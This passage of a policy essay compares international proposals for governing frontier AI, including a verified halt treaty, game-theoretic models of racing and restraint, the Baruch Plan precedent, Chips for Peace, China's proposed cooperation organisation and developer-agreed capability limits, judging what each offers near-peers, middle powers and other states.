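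Under NPT+, a country with no frontier programme would get access to models and accept a permanently lower rank, which Emery-Xu and colleagues think is probably unavoidable. The access might also disappoint, because if ordinary businesses need the same chips that can train dangerous models, the club would have to choose between letting those chips spread and holding back other countries' economies. Scheduled transfers, as in Stafford and Trager's model, would at least give the excluded countries something definite to lose by cheating.

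### A verified halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, think that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The draft treaty in their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore halt development of superintelligence until the danger had passed, possibly for decades.

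The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members must also restrict research that would let developers build more capable models with less computing power. Within 120 days, they must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

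The draft is unusually generous to China. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China as members. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. Both countries would give up frontier training, and the gap between them should stay roughly where it was, because both could keep using their existing models.

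Inspection, China's own intelligence services and the threat of force would help hold the leader to its promise. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to destroying AI hardware. Members may not use these actions to annex territory or change a government. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that a treaty authorizes the actions.

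The draft undermines this protection by requiring the council's consensus to inspect a suspicious site at short notice, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft already limits such inspections to 20 a year in each country. Letting each council member order a few of them without the other's consent would make the leader's promise much easier to check.

A middle power would get far less. It could request an inspection but not insist on one, and either of two foreign governments could block a medium-sized training run by one of its companies. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other states, however, if they have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands and South Korea should probably demand seats before they agree to enforce the controls, while they still have that leverage.

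A country with no frontier programme would give up little by signing, since it has no large training runs to stop. It could lose a lot by refusing, because the treaty denies non-members AI chips in any quantity that might be dangerous. Members might also get security and access to computing power for permitted uses. The draft doesn't specify how much of either, so such a country would be wise to get the amounts in writing.

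If the gap changed because of better algorithms, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds for 30 days, after which both council members would have to approve the change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The research restrictions are meant to slow this decline, but they are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a secret project and taking the risk of abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves.

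Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of great powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no verification system, and its leading members had nuclear weapons to rely on instead. The Soviet Union violated it anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty did restrain great powers, but it limited ships that were hard to hide and did not provide for inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that anything could persuade a state with a large lead to give it up, so a halt should be easier to agree on before any state has such a lead.

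### Would an informed state race to its own destruction?

Scher and colleagues allow for benefits and sanctions but rely more on persuasion. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and think the apparent incentives to defect are illusory. If they are right, a halt would need few inducements.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best argument for mutual restraint. They accept the two main assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a rival that saw defeat coming might attack. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country.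 Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

This makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival does. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. These are the payoffs to one state. (The table in *The Manhattan Trap* gives the 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races, but the argument works only if the racer gets it.)

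| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the state should hold back too as long as

10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is at least one in nine, about 11 per cent, so verification could be quite poor and still work. Katzke and Futerman add that verification should be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because the largest training projects look different from civilian uses and the economy does not yet depend on their results.

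The value of 2 for racing alone is a problem, because a government that thinks the danger is small will value racing alone more highly. If it puts the value at 8, it needs to be 33 per cent sure that its rival will keep the agreement before it does so itself, and at 9.5 it needs to be 67 per cent sure. Above 10, it races whatever the rival does. If the rival knows this, it has to race as well, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so one overconfident government is enough to ruin the agreement for both.

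A state that is certain it will be defeated may prefer either a halt or a race, depending on how it expects the defeat to happen. If it expects to lose the race however fast it moves, racing gains it nothing, and it should welcome a halt. Most middle powers are probably in this position. But a government may expect to be defeated during the halt, perhaps because it thinks the leader will continue in secret or improve its algorithms legally. If that lowers the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 2, racing is the better choice unless the state is completely sure its rival will hold back.

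Katzke and Futerman give an example of the same problem. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system even though it knows the system might destroy it. Inspections that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 per cent would make holding back safer, but more information about the danger would help only if it raised the United States' estimate of the risk of losing control above 20 per cent.

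### The model of a self-interested moratorium

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the two states as equals, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. In the second paper's model, each state either pauses or races. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

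Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, the loser gets nothing (W is 1), and C is 2. Under one of the model's settings, a lagging state that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lagging state pauses | Lagging state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
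| Leader races | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

The leader does better by pausing in both columns, and the lagging state does better by racing in both rows. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". If the leader pauses, the lagging state will pause too only if

C ≥ WP(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/r − 1

Here P is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice, r is the 15 per cent risk from racing, and B measures how much racing improves a state's chances (1.5 in the example). The larger the leader's advantage, the worse the catastrophe has to be before the lagging state will pause.

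| Leader's chance of winning | C at which the lagging state pauses if the leader does | C at which the leader pauses if the lagging state does | C at which the leader pauses even if the lagging state races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the states have equal chances of winning and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, there is no such dilemma. Racing more than triples the lagging state's chance of winning but raises the leader's only from 90 to 98 per cent. The lagging state's recklessness also does harm only if it wins, which happens in only a third of cases even when it races.

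A lagging state would be more willing to pause if defeat were more bearable. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lagging state in the 90 per cent case pauses once C reaches 2.3 instead of 3.7. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because racing then improves a state's chances by less.

Roussel and colleagues leave for future work the case where states disagree about the danger, but their formula can show roughly how much such disagreement matters. Suppose the lagging state in the 90 per cent case thinks that a racer's victory has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 15, while racing helps it as much as before. It would then pause only if C were at least 13, or about 69 if it put the chance at 1 per cent. A government could accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still race because it thought this unlikely.

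Another government might think defeat as bad as catastrophe. If the loss from each is C, the lagging state in this example races however large C is. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test. Not every government would agree with him, and *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states consider falling under a rival's complete control one of the worst possible outcomes.

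A pause in this model also doesn't stop the contest. The states take full precautions, but one of them still wins, so a lagging state that pauses loses nine times out of ten. Such a pause is closer to a careful race than to the halt Scher and colleagues propose.

Suppose instead that nobody wins during a halt and that the halt is worth 0.5 to each state. If a state that breaks the halt has the same chances as one that races alone in the model, the lagging state would comply at any value of C, but the leader only if C was at least 2.25. A real halt therefore makes the leader less willing to comply and the lagging state more willing, as long as the lagging state believes the halt is real.

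Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite expert open letters, American opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This evidence shows growing concern, but mostly in Western countries, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The evidence is also little help in estimating the values that leaders in Washington or Beijing would put on C and W.

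The claim that informed states won't defect from a halt is most plausible for countries with no chance of winning the race, and least plausible for a near-peer that thinks the danger is small or doubts that the leader has really stopped. To keep that state in, a halt would need inspections, limits on the leader's power, and perhaps substantial benefits for it.

### An international monopoly and the Baruch Plan

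Governments could also give the most dangerous work to a single international organisation, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory. No government has handed its frontier programme to such a body. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would need less intrusive inspection than a cap, because inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody else had enough chips, instead of finding out what every data centre was doing.

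The United States considered a plan to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. Under the plan, a UN agency would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear facility with a possible military use. It would spread these facilities among several countries so that if the agency collapsed, no country would be left far behind the others.

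Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version that June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect them. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its uranium and other nuclear resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs and would give them up only at the end.

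Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of the stages as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway after giving up very little.

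The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by putting disarmament first. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, the Security Council veto would stay, and each government would punish its own violators. The United States could not accept that either. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

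Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that other obstacles were more than enough to defeat it without Baruch's changes. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials saw little reason to give up their nuclear monopoly, which they expected to last for years. One war plan assumed that it would probably continue until 1956. Many people in the United States and Britain, including several senior American generals, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

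One lesson of the Baruch Plan's failure is that a lagging state should not have to reveal its secrets before the leader gives up anything. If China had to register all its chips while American companies went on training larger models, it would have good reason to see the agreement as a repeat of that plan. The two sides could instead disclose their chips and stop training larger models in matching steps, though it would be hard to agree on which steps matched.

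China might accept a joint project if it could physically stop the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss training runs that cannot start without cryptographic keys from several governments, and data centres in places where any major power could destroy them. Either would bind the leader better than a promise. China would still have to give up its own frontier programme, and would lose a lot if another state captured the organisation. The Acheson–Lilienthal idea of spreading facilities across countries would limit that loss, though a country could seize whatever was on its territory.

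Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the United States and the European Union could pool their resources and pull so far ahead that other great powers would give up trying to catch up. This would create a monopoly without China's consent, so China would have strong reason to sabotage the effort early.

Middle powers could offer chips and equipment in exchange for votes, but they would need to fix those votes in the founding treaty, before the organisation could do without their contributions. Countries with no frontier programme could be promised a share of the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments in the Global South to hesitate before trusting richer countries with so much power. A monopoly removes the gap between national programmes but creates one between the states that control the organisation and the rest.

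### Access on the leader's conditions

In *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, 2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition of the United States and its allies. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting these efforts, mainly by controlling chip exports and access to cloud computing.

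A coalition of this kind suits a middle power that is already an American ally. The ally would get chips and a say in the rules, but would give up some sales to countries outside the coalition. A country with no frontier AI programme would get useful technology if it accepted the coalition's conditions. But its suppliers could change those conditions later, and it would have few ways to object.

The proposal offers much less to China, which would have to accept rules its rivals had written or go without their chips. Regulating American developers might make accidents less likely, but it would not limit how the American government used a decisive lead. If the gap widened, China would have no right to new terms. Limits on the winner's power would have to come from measures such as those of Patell and Guest.

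American policy has gone much further with export controls than with the other two commitments. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The November 2026 rule then required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. These measures concern who may use American technology, but do not guarantee continued supply to countries that follow the rules. A supply guaranteed for several years would give those countries a much better reason to enforce the rules.

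### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China made a competing offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share AI's benefits, help developing countries build their own AI capabilities, and coordinate national rules. The plan did not limit training or penalize dangerous development.

As a lagging state, China would gain status and perhaps customers for its chips and models. It would give up little, but it would get no protection against the United States, because nothing in the plan restrains a country that pulls ahead. If China became the leader, the other members would have only its promise to keep sharing.

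Countries with no frontier programme have the most to gain. They could get training, models and a larger voice without taking on many obligations, and a second supplier would help them bargain with Washington. A middle power that depends on American chips or military protection would have to be more careful, because it might lose more from American displeasure than it gained from joining.

The proposal addresses status and development, which most plans for a halt treat as secondary. An agreement that capped training, offered those benefits, and withdrew them from violators would be stronger than a cap or the benefits alone.

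### Limits agreed among developers

The newest proposal, made by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, is for AI developers to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

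They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

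A limit on AI capabilities would favor a near-peer such as China more than a limit on computing power would. The leader would reach the limit first and have to wait, while Chinese developers could keep improving until they caught up. The leader also could not use better algorithms to stay ahead, as it could under a limit on computing power. Because a capability limit would let rivals catch up, the leader might insist on raising it just as they approached it.

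China could not yet rely on such limits, because even if American companies kept to them, the American government would still be free to build or buy something more powerful. A developer could also interpret a poor measure in its own favour, and other developers could do little except leave. A joint technical body, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, could judge whether the safeguards were adequate before anyone exceeded a limit, and governments could back the body's decisions with law.

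Middle powers and countries with no frontier programme would benefit if the limits prevented an accident, but they would get no access or income and have no say in when developers moved on. Under the proposal, they would lose little by hosting a company that ignored the limits. Changing that would require adding the chip controls and shared benefits of the other plans.

### The proposals compared

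| Proposal | Near-peer | Middle power | State with no frontier programme | What binds the leader, and who enforces | If the gap changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | Gets a place in the club; gives up little | Gets benefits, perhaps protection; gives up frontier AI | Gets online access; accepts a lower rank | Only norms; the club polices outsiders | No protection for a member that falls behind |
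| Verified halt | Gets a veto; gives up frontier training | Gets safety but little say; gives up frontier training | Gets chips for permitted uses; accepts monitoring | Inspection and the threat of attack; the United States and China enforce | Both must agree to lasting changes in the limits |
| International monopoly | Gets shared control; gives up its own programme | Gets votes if it bargains early; gives up leverage | Gets a promised share; has to trust the organisation | Shared keys or exposed sites, if the treaty includes them | Control of the organisation matters more |
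| Coalition offering access | Gets chips only on its rivals' terms | Gets chips and influence; gives up some sales | Gets technology; becomes dependent | Domestic regulation; the coalition controls supplies | The leader can change the terms |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Gives China status; costs it little | Gets a second supplier; risks American displeasure | Gets training and models; gives up little | Nothing | No answer |
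| Limits among developers | Gets time to catch up; gives up little until then | Gets some safety; has no role | Gets some safety; has no role | Companies' promises; no outside enforcer | The leader may push to raise the limit |
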